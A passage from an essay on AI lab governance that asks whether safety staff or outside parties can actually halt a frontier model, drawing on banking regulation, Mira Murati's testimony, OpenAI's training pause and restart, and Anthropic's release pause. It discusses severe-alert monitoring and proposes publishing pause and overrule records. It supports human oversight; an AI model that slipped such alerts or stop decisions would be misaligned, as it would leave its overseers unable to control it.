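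These powers don't guarantee that anyone will use them in time. The Swiss regulator FINMA worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Giving an outsider the power to stop a model would also create problems. The outsider might be wrong, and a needless delay could cost a company billions of dollars or help a less careful competitor. Someone would have to decide what evidence justifies a stop and who can review it. Such questions took a long time to settle in banking, which began with a simpler arrangement. Before the United States had a central bank, an association of New York banks examined its members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed. AI companies could make a similar agreement without waiting for a law, though they would probably need one to make it last.

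### Signs that a power is real

The most convincing evidence that a person can stop a model is a case where they did so against the wishes of someone more senior. The closest public example for a frontier model is Mira Murati's testimony that she made sure OpenAI reviewed a model that Altman had told her was exempt. If her account is right, she changed what the company did, but getting a model reviewed is easier than blocking its release.

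Delays that hurt a company are also good evidence that it follows its documents. OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face incident, which included pausing some training, came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models may turn out to be similar evidence, but it had lasted less than a week by early December.

These delays show that the companies can stop, but not whether a safety team can make them stop, because the chief executive may have wanted the delay anyway. To judge that, outsiders would need to know who first proposed each delay, who opposed it and who made the final decision.

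They would also need to know who decided to restart. OpenAI did pause in early July, but it restarted after about two days, before the people in charge understood what had gone wrong. A record of the restart should therefore list the questions that were still open and name the person who accepted the risk.

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule could provide regular evidence of this kind. The company could publish how many severe alerts its staff received, how often they paused the activity, and how often a manager overruled them. An embedded evaluator could compare a sample of the alerts with the logs. If staff had paused costly runs several times and kept their jobs, outsiders would have good reason to believe that staff could stop a run in practice.
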